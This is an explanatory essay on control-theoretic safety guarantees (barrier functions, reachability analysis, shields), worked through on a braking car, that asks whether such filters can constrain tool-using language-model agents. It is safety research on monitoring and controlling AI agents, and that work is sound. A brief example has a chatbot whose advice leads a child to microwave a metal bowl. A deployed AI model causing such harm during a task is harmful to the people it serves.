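# Whether control-theoretic safety guarantees can extend to open-ended general agents

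## What does a control-theoretic safety guarantee promise?

Control theory is the engineering and mathematics of steering systems that change over time, such as aircraft, power grids and robots. Given a mathematical description of a machine and of the conditions that must never arise, an engineer can sometimes prove that the machine will avoid those conditions for as long as it runs, whatever commands it receives. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists applications to road vehicles, walking robots, air traffic control, aircraft and spacecraft.

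Language models with access to software tools can now send messages, change files and spend money. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue in *Human-AI Safety* that engineers should extend control theory's safety methods to systems like these. Whether they can depends on what these methods guarantee in the cases where they work.

### A car, a wall and the basic terms

Picture a car driving straight at a wall. The *state*, written x, is the information about the car and its surroundings that, together with the next action, determines what can happen next. Two numbers will do here: the distance to the wall and the speed. The *action*, u, is what the controller chooses at each step, in this case how hard to brake or accelerate. Anything else that affects the outcome goes into the *disturbance*, d, which covers wet patches and worn brakes and also plain error in the engineer's model. The *dynamics*, f,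 is the rule that gives the next state from these three. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, write it as

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ)

where k counts the time steps. The equation has no place for history. If the brakes fade after a long descent, then brake temperature belongs in x, and the state has grown to three numbers.

The *failure set*, F, contains every state that must never occur. For the car, these are the states in which the distance to the wall is zero. Realistic specifications are longer but have the same form. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a small vehicle on a race track, whose state has five numbers: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. Its failure set contains every state in which the vehicle is off the track, moves slower than 0.1 or faster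 than 1.5 metres per second, or turns faster than 60 degrees a second.

### Why a state can be unsafe before anything has gone wrong

Blocking only those actions whose immediate result lies in F is not enough to guarantee safety. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it will in about a hundredth of a second, and no action available to the driver can prevent it.

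If the brakes can reduce a car's speed by at most b metres per second every second, a car moving at speed v needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 100 miles per hour (roughly 45 metres per second), with b at 8, that is about 125 metres. Every state with that speed and a shorter distance is therefore already lost, although only the states at distance zero are failures. The *safe set*, Ω, excludes the lost states and contains only states from which some way of acting avoids F at all future times.

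Disturbances shrink the safe set further. If the road might be wet, and a wet road halves the braking deceleration b to 4, an engineer who wants a guarantee has to plan for the lower value. The stopping distance then doubles to about 250 metres, which is overcautious on a dry day.

Nobody can check an infinite future step by step, so engineers use a definition that only requires checking one step ahead. A safe set Ω must not overlap F, and from each state in Ω there must be an action that keeps the next state in Ω for every disturbance within the assumed range. A system that starts in Ω then never has to leave. Control theorists call such a set *controlled-invariant*. The hard part of most work in this field is finding one large enough to be useful, and barrier functions, reachability analysis and shields differ mainly in how they find such a set.

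Small safe sets are easy to find, but a valid guarantee is nearly worthless if little of the machine's useful behaviour fits inside Ω. A robot that never moves will not bump into a stationary chair, but Hsu and colleagues note that it may not satisfy some customers. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that took the motorway exit because they could not find a merge they could certify as safe. In Wang and colleagues' race track example, standing still counts as a failure, so the safe set has to consist of states from which the vehicle can keep lapping.

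The same ideas apply outside robotics. Bajcsy and Fisac describe a child who asks a chatbot for help making food. The chatbot recommends fetching a bowl, which harms nobody. Some steps later, the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. To prevent the fire, the chatbot should have specified a microwave-safe bowl when it first recommended fetching one.

### The filter and the fallback

A *safety filter*, φ, sits between the controller and the machine and checks each action the controller proposes. If the action keeps the system in the safe set, the filter lets it through. Otherwise the filter blocks the action or replaces it, typically with one from a *fallback*, π, which is a policy designed only to avoid failure. For the car, the fallback is full braking.

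Hsu and colleagues prove a general theorem about filters of this type. Their argument assumes that the fallback would keep the system out of F forever if it took over at the start and stayed in control. The filter accepts the controller's proposed action only if the fallback would still succeed from whatever state comes next, under every disturbance in the assumed range. Otherwise, the filter applies the fallback, which the previous check has already shown to work. In both cases, the fallback would also succeed from the next state, so the same reasoning applies at every later step. The fallback may never run, but the filter keeps it available.

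### The guarantee is a conditional

Put together, the promise has this form. If

1. the system starts in the safe set,
2. the dynamics and the assumed range of disturbances cover what really happens,
3. the filter has the true state to work with, and
4. every action passes through the filter,

then the state never enters F.

A weaker version replaces the last line with a guarantee that the system stays out of F with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer picks a small δ. Often this holds only for a fixed number of steps. Failures can then happen even when all four conditions hold, whereas a failure under the stronger version means that one of them was false. Hsu and colleagues think the probabilistic version is appropriate for a robot vacuum cleaner, where the occasional mishap is tolerable. They are warier of it for self-driving cars, because many dangerous events are so extreme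 that they rarely occur, and a statistical assessment can miss them.

The third condition can also be relaxed. When sensors leave the state uncertain, the engineer can track every state consistent with the readings so far and require safety for all of them. This is sound, but the filter can then allow fewer actions.

A control-theoretic safety guarantee covers a named class of failures under named conditions. People sometimes object that such guarantees aim at "absolute safety" and so set an impossible standard, which Hsu and colleagues rightly call a misreading. Engineers of self-driving cars call these conditions the *operational design domain*, which may limit a vehicle to certain roads, weather or hours of the day. The guarantee does not apply outside that domain. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point about models. When the real system departs significantly from the equations, guarantees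 that rest on the equations no longer hold, although the proof is still correct for the system the equations describe.

An engineer can guard against surprises by assuming larger disturbances, but only up to a point, because a model that allows for more possible events is more likely to be true but certifies fewer states as safe. Hsu and colleagues note that some model of the form above will fit any recorded history. Their extreme case is f(x, u, d) = d, where d may be any state. This model can never be wrong, but it is useless, because the disturbance alone determines the next state, which could be a failure, so no state is safe and Ω is empty.

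A safety guarantee can hold even when much about the environment is unknown. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot in a building it has no map of. The filter rejects any movement after which the robot could not brake to a stop within the space its sensors have already found to be free. This works without knowing what the building contains, provided that the robot's motion is known exactly, its sensors never report an occupied space as free, and its surroundings don't move.

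### Filtering a controller and verifying it

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

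The system didn't need a proof or a prediction of what the pilot would do, because it worked from where the aircraft was heading and which maneuvers it could still make. A safety filter likewise needs no proof about the controller it wraps. *Verifying* a controller means proving something about the controller itself, for instance that a neural network never outputs a dangerous command for any input in some range. Hobbs and colleagues write that large networks are often too complex for such proofs. *Filtering* leaves the controller unchanged and proves something about the combined system of controller and filter. Hsu and colleagues' theorem holds for every possible task policy, including policies that are incompetent, random or designed to crash.

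As Hobbs and colleagues point out, this means that checking the filter does not get harder as the controller gets more complicated, and engineers do not have to repeat the check when they change the controller. Both properties matter a great deal for language models, because nobody can fully read their inner workings and companies replace them every few months. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) attach their certificate to the interface between the model and its tools so that it still holds when the model changes.

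The guarantee covers only the failure set F. A controller behind a perfect filter may still be incompetent or dishonest, may constantly push against the edge of the safe set, and may do any amount of harm that the designers left out of F. Hobbs and colleagues say that a filter should add to engineers' confidence in a controller, not replace it.

### An open-ended agent in an office

Here, an *open-ended general agent* is an AI system that accepts tasks nobody listed in advance and acts in an environment where nobody can list every possible event. For example, a company might give a language-model agent access to its email, shared files and payment system. On Monday someone asks it to chase unpaid invoices, on Tuesday to prepare documents for an audit, and on Wednesday to sort out a quarrel with a supplier. It handles each task in the loop that Baheri and Wei describe, issuing a command to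 one of its tools, reading the result and choosing the next command until the task is finished.

Here, "open-ended" means that the range of an agent's tasks and surroundings is not fixed. The office agent is open-ended in this sense even if it never invents anything. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for systems that keep producing things new to an observer, and classes ordinary language-model agents as traditional.

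The terms used for the car apply fairly easily to a language-model agent. Baheri and Wei describe the language model as a controller and the software around it as the machine under control. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) define the other terms for an agent that shops on a user's behalf. Its actions are strings of text, its dynamics include the money that leaves the account with each purchase, and its failure set could be every bank balance below the user's monthly cost of living. The office agent can also do harm that it cannot undo, such as wiring a payment or deleting a database.

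What may not carry over is a set of assumptions that the car satisfied almost without notice. Two of them show up in Wang and colleagues' advice to engineers, who should choose a method largely by asking whether they have equations for the dynamics and how many numbers the state contains. A third comes before any choice of method, because someone has to be able to write F down. Each is in doubt in the office:

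- Known dynamics, or learned dynamics with a trustworthy bound on the error. No equation gives what a supplier will do on receiving an email, and Pandya and colleagues grant that an agent does not in general know the true state of its world or how that state changes.
- A state of few dimensions. The standard numerical method for computing the largest safe set handles no more than about six continuous variables, according to Hsu and colleagues, whereas the natural state of a language-model agent is, for Baheri and Wei, the entire transcript of its work so far, which has no fixed limit.
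- A definable failure set. "The account is overdrawn" picks out a set of states, but "the agent has betrayed a client's confidence" depends on who the client is, what was confidential and what the recipient already knew.

Researchers disagree about how serious these doubts are. Bajcsy and Fisac concede that, before their own paper, safety filters existed only for physical systems with a few measurable quantities and well-understood laws, and they treat closing that gap as a research programme. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, are more pessimistic. They hold that designers cannot list an agent's possible failures in advance, and that agents' environments "structurally violate" the requirement of known dynamics on which shields depend. They assert the second claim in passing, without arguing for it,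 and Baheri and Wei try to get around the problem by estimating the dynamics from an agent's logs.

Other assumptions usually go unstated. *SiLR* (2026), a proposal for checking the tool commands of language-model agents, notes that earlier shields assume a fixed set of actions and either a backup policy or a model of the dynamics for looking ahead. The car met both assumptions, since its controls were fixed and it could brake as a backup. An agent that can write and run its own programs has no obvious fixed set of actions, and it is unclear what its backup policy would be in the middle of a dispute with a supplier.

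## How do barrier functions, reachability analysis and shields work?

We can work out by hand how barrier functions, reachability analysis and shields each find a controlled-invariant set for the car driving at a wall.

From here on, d is the distance to the wall in metres, and disturbances take the letter w, as they do in Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*. The speed v is in metres per second. The action u is the braking, in metres per second per second, and the driver can choose anything from 5 (full braking) to −5 (full acceleration). With a dot for a quantity's rate of change, the dynamics are

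ḋ = −v and v̇ = −u

The car cannot reverse. A failure is any state with d below zero, so a car that stops with its bumper just touching the wall has not failed. Full braking stops the car in v²/10 metres, so the largest possible safe set contains every state with d ≥ v²/10. At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), the car needs at least 40 metres.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function*, h, gives every state a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. A natural choice for the car is

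h = d − v²/10

which is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. At 20 metres per second and 60 metres from the wall, h is 20.

The filter's job is to keep h from dropping below zero, so the engineer needs to know how braking affects it. Differentiating h and substituting the dynamics gives

ḣ = −v + vu/5 = v(u/5 − 1)

Under full braking, ḣ is zero, because the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate. With any less braking, h falls.

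One could simply forbid h from ever falling. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, say that earlier work on barrier functions did this, and they consider it too restrictive. For the car it would mean full braking whenever the wheels turn, even a kilometre from the wall. Their own condition lets h fall, but more slowly the less of it remains:

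ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here α is any continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice multiplies h by a constant decay rate. With a rate of 0.5, the condition for the car becomes

v(u/5 − 1) ≥ −0.5(d − v²/10)

and solving for u gives u ≥ 5 − 2.5h/v.

For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, h is zero at 40 metres from the wall, and the car must brake fully. At 60 metres, h is 20 and the condition is 20(u/5 − 1) ≥ −10, so the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. At 80 metres, h is 40 and the condition becomes u ≥ 0, so the driver doesn't have to brake but must not accelerate. At 100 metres the driver may accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s², and from 120 metres outwards the filter imposes no limit.

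Obeying this inequality keeps the car safe forever because h can never fall below zero. On the edge of the safe set, h is zero, so α(h) is also zero and the condition does not allow h to decrease. Since h changes continuously, it would have to pass through zero to become negative, and at zero it cannot decrease. Ames and colleagues make this argument precise with a classical result, Nagumo's theorem, and conclude that the set is *forward invariant*, meaning that a system that starts inside it under such a controller stays inside. With a constant decay rate of 0.5 per second, h after t seconds is at least h₀e^(−0.5t), where h₀ is its starting value. A car that starts with h at 40 metres still has a margin of at least 5.4 metres after four seconds, whatever the driver tries.

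For the argument to work, every safe state must have an action that satisfies the inequality. The word "control" in the name refers to this requirement. The car meets it because full braking gives ḣ = 0, which is at least −0.5h whenever h is non-negative. Ames and colleagues show that if the inequality also holds in a region around the safe set, a system pushed out of the set will head back towards it. The car cannot satisfy the inequality anywhere outside its safe set, because once it has too little room to stop, braking cannot restore that room.

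### Changing the driver's command as little as possible

The inequality usually leaves a range of acceptable actions, and the filter has to pick one. The standard method picks the acceptable action closest to what the driver asked for. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the usual form, which for the car is

minimise (u − u_driver)² subject to ḣ ≥ −0.5h and −5 ≤ u ≤ 5

This is a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. The constraints are linear because u enters the dynamics linearly, as it does in most vehicles and robots when engineers choose the inputs sensibly. Such programs are quick to solve. Ames and colleagues mention related controllers that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on scale cars and a human-sized walking robot.

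With a single input, the filter needs no solver. It applies the larger of the driver's braking and 5 − 2.5h/v. At 20 metres per second and 60 metres, it raises a driver's braking from 1 to 2.5 but leaves braking of 4 unchanged.

The decay rate sets how early the filter intervenes. If the engineer raises it from 0.5 to 2, the filter imposes nothing at 60 metres and starts to require braking only at 50. The proof holds equally for both rates, so the engineer chooses based on comfort and how much they trust the brakes.

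Ames and colleagues put the car's task into the same program. Their example is adaptive cruise control, in which a car holds a set speed unless a slower vehicle is in front. The set speed is a soft constraint, which the program may violate for a penalty, and the safe following distance is a hard constraint. In their simulation, the car starts at 18 metres per second, 150 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 10, with a set speed of 22. It reaches 22 while the gap is large enough, then slows to match the vehicle ahead.

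### Finding a function that works

The proof assumes that h is given, so the engineer must first find one. Hobbs and colleagues require the action to appear in the first derivative of h. The distance d, an obvious first choice for the car, does not meet this requirement. Its derivative is −v, which does not contain u, so no choice of braking affects the inequality at the present instant. Braking changes speed directly, and distance only through speed. High-order barrier functions are the standard constructions for such cases, but Ames and colleagues warned in 2016 that their construction might no longer be valid once the input has limits.

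Ames and colleagues start from a rule of thumb that drivers should keep a following distance in metres of at least 1.8 times their speed in metres per second. Applied to the wall, this gives a second candidate, h = d − 1.8v. This time u appears in the derivative, and the function would work if the brakes had unlimited force. But at 20 metres per second, the edge of the set where h ≥ 0 is 36 metres from the wall, and staying inside the set there would take braking of 20/1.8, or about 11 metres per second squared. The brakes can manage only 5, so the function is valid for the wall only at speeds up to 9 metres per second.

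When this happens, the quadratic program has no solution and the filter has no output. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study this conflict between safety constraints and the limits of brakes and motors in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For systems with linear dynamics, they derive tests that identify the region where the program always has a solution. One of their examples is the double integrator, a system like the car here, whose input changes its speed and whose speed changes its position. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, lists a fallback for failed optimisation among the things a safety filter needs.

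Ames and colleagues' first cruise controller kept the required following distance in simulation but broke the usual comfort limits on acceleration and braking. They replaced its barrier function with two others that account for the available force: a simple, conservative one, and a more complicated one that gives the largest possible safe set if rolling resistance is ignored. Their other example keeps a car within 0.9 metres of the middle of its lane. For a car drifting sideways at speed s, the barrier function is the distance left to the limit minus s²/(2a), where a is the greatest permitted sideways acceleration. With a at 5, the subtracted term is s²/10, so this is the braking formula applied to sideways motion.

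The engineer has to supply the equations of motion, the limits on the action, and the functions h and α, then check a condition on single states. Wang and colleagues caution that a "certificate" is not necessarily quick to check, and this condition has to hold at every point of the boundary.

The proof assumes that the controller's output varies smoothly enough with the state for the equations of motion to have a unique solution. Ames and colleagues prove that this assumption holds for the quadratic program without limits on the input, but state that it was not assured with limits.

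### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis spares the engineer the search for h by computing it. The starting point is a *margin function*, l, which says how far a state is from failure right now. For the car, l is just d. The *value function*, V, is the smallest margin that will occur from now on if the controller does its best to keep that smallest margin large:

V(x) = max over all ways of braking of the minimum over all future times of l

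A state is safe exactly when V is at least zero. If V is negative, every way of driving eventually leads to a crash.

The best plan for the car is full braking, and the smallest distance then occurs when the car has stopped. That distance is d − v²/10, so

V = d − v²/10

This is the same function as the earlier barrier function, so V ≥ 0 gives the same safe set. Someone had to think of including the stopping distance in the barrier function, whereas reachability analysis computes it. Wang and colleagues point out that the result is always the largest safe set, since V is negative wherever no action can keep the system safe.

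The car's value function was easy because the best plan was obvious. In general V solves a *Hamilton–Jacobi equation*, which for an unlimited time horizon and no disturbance reads

min { max over u of ∇V(x)·f(x, u), l(x) − V(x) } = 0

f(x, u) is the rate of change of the state, and ∇V is the gradient, the list of V's slopes in each direction of the state. Their product is the rate at which V changes when the controller applies u. The second term, l − V, can't be negative, because the smallest future margin is never larger than the present one. The equation requires that neither term is negative and at least one is zero, so either the present moment is the closest the system will come to failure, or the best available action keeps V constant.

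The car's value function passes this test. Its slope is 1 with respect to d and −v/5 with respect to v, so V changes at the rate −v + vu/5. This rate is largest at u = 5, where it is zero. The other term is v²/10, which is never negative.

### How a computer finds the value function

Few systems have a formula for V, so a program usually approximates it on a grid of states. In discrete time, with a disturbance w included, the equation becomes

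V(x) = min { l(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

where f now gives the next state. The program first sets V equal to l everywhere, which amounts to looking zero steps ahead. It then applies the right-hand side to every grid point, which looks one step ahead, and repeats until the values stop changing.

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 35 metres from the wall, with no disturbances. The value starts at 35 and is recalculated by looking ahead one more second at a time. Under full braking, the car covers 17.5 metres in the first second, 12.5 in the second, 7.5 in the third and 2.5 in the fourth. The value therefore falls to 17.5, 5, −2.5 and then −5, where it stays because the car has stopped. Looking only two seconds ahead would wrongly classify the starting state as safe, because the value is still positive at that point.

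The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which matters little for a car with two.

Pandya and colleagues apply a discrete equation of this type to language-model agents, but they average over the possible next states, while the equation above takes the worst one. An action can therefore look safe even if it might lead to disaster. For example, if the next state has a value of 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, the average is 7.

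### The game against the disturbance

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a tutorial by Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), treats safety as a game between two players. One player picks the control and tries to avoid failure, while the other picks the disturbance and tries to cause it. In the tutorial's example, two aircraft must stay five miles apart. The pilot of one aircraft is the first player, and the other aircraft is treated as the disturbance.

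In the game, the disturbance gets to see the control before it moves. Bansal and colleagues explain that this does not mean anyone believes the wind reacts to the pilot. Among all the disturbances that could occur, one will be the worst for whatever the controller does, and a guarantee has to cover that one. In the equation, the first term becomes

max over u of min over w of ∇V(x)·f(x, u, w)

and the equation takes the name Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs.

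Suppose a tailwind, a slope or an overestimate of the brakes can reduce the car's braking by up to 1 metre per second per second while it moves. The controller's best move is still u = 5, the opponent's best move is w = 1, and the car slows at 4 metres per second per second. The value function becomes d − v²/8, and the distance the car needs to stop from 20 metres per second rises from 40 to 50 metres.

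Bansal and colleagues reach the same result by computing the states from which the disturbance can force the system into failure despite the best control. They call these states the *backward reachable set*, and the safe set is everything else. Strictly, their backward reachable set contains the states from which failure can occur at the exact end of a time period, while a backward reachable *tube* contains those from which it can occur at any moment within the period. Safety requires the tube because a check at the end of the period can miss an earlier failure. For example, two aircraft might pass within a mile of each other after two minutes and be ten miles apart after five.

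The calculation also yields a controller that can serve as the fallback. In every state, it takes the action that maximises the expression above, which is the best available action for avoiding failure. For the car, this is always full braking. The engineer supplies the equations of motion, the limits on the action, the range of disturbances and the margin function. If the computed V is correct, the proof covers every disturbance in the specified range.

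### Braking late or braking early

Value functions and barrier functions usually come with different filters. Wang and colleagues describe the reachability filter as a switch that leaves the driver in control inside the safe set and hands control to the fallback at the edge. If a driver coasts towards the wall at 20 metres per second, this filter does nothing until the car is 40 metres away, then brakes as hard as it can. The barrier filter with a decay rate of 0.5 starts braking just inside 80 metres, gently at first.

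The switch interferes least, but when a driver keeps pushing towards the edge, it can flip back and forth and make the car jerk. It also leaves no time to spare. *Physical AI* notes that safe switching needs enough lead time to cover delays in sensing and in the switch itself. At 20 metres per second, a coasting car travels 2 metres in a tenth of a second, so a delay that long means it would have to switch at 42 metres. These problems come more from design habits than from the mathematics. The car's V satisfies the barrier condition, so an engineer could compute V by reachability and use it in the quadratic program.

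### Shields

Unlike the previous two methods, a *shield* doesn't need equations of motion or a state made of numbers that vary smoothly. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, designed shields for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Such a program may have to crash before it learns to avoid crashing, so the shield protects it during learning as well as afterwards.

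The engineer first builds a finite model of the environment, the *abstraction*. For the car, let time run in steps of one second and let speed take only the values 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. Divide the road into cells of 2.5 metres and let k be the number of whole cells between the car and the wall. There are three actions, each lasting a full second: brake at 5, hold the speed, or accelerate at 5. If n is the speed divided by 5, then

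- braking moves the car 2n − 1 cells and lowers n by one (a car at rest stays where it is)
- holding moves it 2n cells
- accelerating moves it 2n + 1 cells and raises n by one, up to the top speed

The abstraction must be conservative, meaning it includes everything the real environment might do, though it may include more. For example, a real speed between two listed values would have to count as the higher one.

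Next comes the rule, which the engineer writes in *linear temporal logic*, ordinary logic with added symbols for time. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". The rule for the car is

G(k ≥ 0)

A computer then solves a *safety game* between the controller, which chooses actions, and the environment, which determines what happens in response. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the controller has a strategy from there that keeps the game in safe states whatever the environment does. This is the same idea as controlled invariance, applied to a finite set of states.

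The algorithm starts with every state that isn't a crash, and in each pass it removes the states in which every action might lead to a crash or to a state already removed. At 20 metres per second (n = 4), the first pass removes everything closer than 7 cells, since even a braking car covers 7 cells in the next second. The second pass raises the limit to 12 cells, the third to 15 and the fourth to 16. A fifth pass removes nothing, and the remaining states are the *winning region*. In general the car needs n² cells. Each cell is 2.5 metres long, so this distance is v²/10 metres, or 40 metres at this speed, which gives the same set as before.

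The last step is to go through the winning region and keep, for each state, the actions that are certain to lead back into it. This list of permitted actions is the shield. For the car it depends on the distance to the wall:

| Speed (m/s) | Braking permitted from | Holding speed permitted from | Accelerating permitted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0 m | 5 m |
| 5 | 2.5 m | 7.5 m | 17.5 m |
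| 10 | 10 m | 20 m | 35 m |
| 15 | 22.5 m | 37.5 m | 57.5 m |
| 20 | 40 m | 60 m | (top speed) |

The shield lets a car travelling at 20 metres per second hold its speed when it is 60 metres from an obstacle, because one second later it will be 40 metres away and can still stop. At 59 metres the car may not hold its speed, because a second later it would be too close to stop. The reachability filter would let the car hold its speed until it was 40 metres away, but the shield has to intervene earlier because it can act only once a second.

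So far the environment in this game has had no choices. Suppose a slippery patch may carry a moving car one extra cell in any second. The controller has to allow for this every second, so one second of braking from speed n now takes 2n cells, and stopping completely takes n(n + 1). At 20 metres per second, the stopping distance rises from 16 cells to 20, or 50 metres.

### Rules about sequences, and what the proof says

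Temporal logic can also express rules about the order of events. Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while a valve is open, and out at anything up to 1 litre a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to spare the valve, each new setting has to last at least three seconds. One half of the valve rule reads

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

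which means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for two steps after that. No reading of the water level can tell whether someone is breaking this rule. The solution is to translate the rule into an automaton, a small machine that keeps track of how long the valve has had its present setting, and to add the automaton's condition to the state. The rule about sequences then becomes a set of forbidden states again.

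The combined game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because an open valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres may come in while nothing flows out. The 93-litre limit is derived from the rule and the flow rates, much as the stopping distance was derived from the brakes.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct and interfere as little as possible. A shield only leads from one winning state to another, and every winning state has at least one permitted action, so the system never breaks the rule and never gets stuck. The shield blocks an action only if there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction and everything seen so far, in which taking that action would carry a real chance of breaking the rule no matter what the agent did later.

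Both proofs depend on the abstraction being correct. If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the game counts this as a win for the controller. Alshiekh and colleagues need this convention because the controller would otherwise have to prepare for events that are impossible in the model. As a result, the guarantee ends at the first such event.

"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" describes two places to put a shield. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe, so it also works for a trained agent that has no information about the shield. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. If the agent is still learning, the designers must also decide whether to penalize it for choices the shield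 replaces. Even with penalties, the trained agent isn't guaranteed to avoid unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay on.

The work needed to build a shield depends on the rule and the abstraction, however complicated the rest of the state is. The car's shield would be the same even if the agent also had to choose a route, talk to passengers and save fuel. But someone has to build the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues, discussing earlier methods in this area, say that a faithful and sufficiently precise abstraction of a physical environment is hard to obtain.

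### Probabilistic shields

A shield that treats every possible event as certain can be very cautious. If the engineer knows how likely the events are, a *probabilistic shield* can block actions according to their risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues presented this type in a 2020 paper, which *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) builds on.

The finite model now gives a probability for each possible next state. For each state and action, the computer works out the probability that the system will break the rule within some number of steps if it takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield permits the action if this probability is below a threshold.

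Suppose the slippery patch turns up in any given second with probability 0.1, independently of the other seconds. A car at 20 metres per second needs four seconds of braking and 16 cells, plus one cell for every slip. The risk of a crash under full braking depends on how many cells it has:

| Cells to the wall | Distance | Risk of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 m | 34% |
| 17 | 42.5 m | 5.2% |
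| 18 | 45 m | 0.37% |
| 19 | 47.5 m | 0.01% |
| 20 | 50 m | 0 |

With a threshold of 1%, the car needs 45 metres. The worst-case shield asked for 50, and the model without slippery patches for 40.

The saving of 5 metres comes with a weaker guarantee. A car that accepts a 1% risk in each of 100 separate approaches to a wall has a 63% chance of at least one crash. Bad luck can also leave the car in a state where no action meets the threshold. If the car starts to brake at 18 cells and slips in the first second, it has 10 cells left at 15 metres per second, and even full braking now carries a risk of 2.8%. A shield that blocked every action above 1% would permit none. A shield can instead compare each action with the safest one available and block only those that are much riskier. The safest action is then always permitted, but the designers can no longer quote the threshold as a bound on the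 risk. Worst-case shields do not run out of permitted actions, because every winning state has one that leads to another winning state.

### Inputs and guarantees

All the guarantees in the table require the system to start in the safe set and the filter to know the true state.

| Method | What the engineer supplies | What the computer does | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion in which the action enters linearly; limits on the action; the function h; the decay function α | Solves a small quadratic program at every step | The state stays where h ≥ 0, as long as an action within the limits always satisfies the condition |
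| Reachability analysis | Equations of motion; limits on the action; the range of disturbances; a margin function | Computes the value function in advance, usually on a grid | The state stays where V ≥ 0 under every disturbance in the range, and no larger safe set exists, up to numerical error |
| Shield | A finite abstraction that covers everything the environment can do; a rule in temporal logic; a finite list of actions | Solves the safety game in advance | The system never breaks the rule, and the shield blocks only actions that could lead to a violation under the abstraction |
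| Probabilistic shield | A finite model with correct probabilities; a rule; a time horizon; a risk threshold | Computes the risk of each action | Each permitted action has a risk below the threshold over the horizon, if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards |

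## Does the guarantee survive when the dynamics are learned?

The car's filter relied on full braking slowing the car by 5 metres per second every second. Suppose an engineer estimated this figure from a few test drives, but the true figure, with worn brakes, is 4. At 20 metres per second and 45 metres from the wall, the barrier function d − v²/10 equals 5, so the filter treats the car as safe. But with its worn brakes, the car needs 50 metres to stop. Even if it brakes fully immediately, it hits the wall at √(20² − 2 × 4 × 45), or about 6 metres per second.

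The condition that failed requires the modeled dynamics and the assumed disturbances to cover what really happens. An engineer who learns the dynamics from data has to replace it with a condition about the data.

### Subtracting the model error

Let f̂ be the learned model and r a bound on its error, so that the true rate of change of the state never differs from f̂ by more than r. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give the standard repair, a robust barrier condition:

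∇h(x)·f̂(x, u) − r‖∇h(x)‖ ≥ −γh(x)

The first term is the rate at which h changes according to the model, and γ is the decay rate. ‖∇h‖ measures how steep h is, so an error of size r can make the true rate lower than the modelled rate by at most r‖∇h‖. If the inequality holds after this subtraction, the real system satisfies the ordinary barrier condition, and the same proof applies.

For the car, only the braking is uncertain, by up to 1 metre per second per second, and h = d − v²/10 has slope −v/5 with respect to speed. With a decay rate of 0.5, the condition becomes

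v(u/5 − 1) − v/5 ≥ −0.5h

On the edge of the safe set, where h is zero, this requires braking of at least 6, but the filter can command only 5. So d − v²/10 is not a barrier function for a car with uncertain brakes, and the engineer has to find another. The function d − v²/8, which reachability analysis gave for the same disturbance, works. This function is negative at 45 metres, so the filter no longer certifies that state. At 60 metres the new filter requires braking of 4, where the old one required 2.5, and it starts braking just inside 100 metres instead of 80.

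A looser bound requires a larger safety margin. If r is 5, the brakes might do nothing, so no distance is safe for a moving car. *Learning to Nudge* (2026), which applies the method to a robot working among cluttered objects, notes that the sufficient margin is proportional to the model's error, so better data gives the robot more room to act.

### Where the bound comes from

The guarantee now depends on r. A common source of r is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that fits a function to measurements and returns an estimate and a standard deviation for every input. Its *kernel*, a formula for how similar two inputs are, determines how much each measurement affects the estimates at nearby inputs. The standard deviation therefore grows with distance from the training data. *Controller for Incremental Input-to-State Practical Stabilization of Partially Unknown systems* (2025) describes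 the standard deviation as an indication of the model's fidelity. After test drives at 10 and 15 metres per second, the band around the estimated braking is narrow near those speeds and wide at 30.

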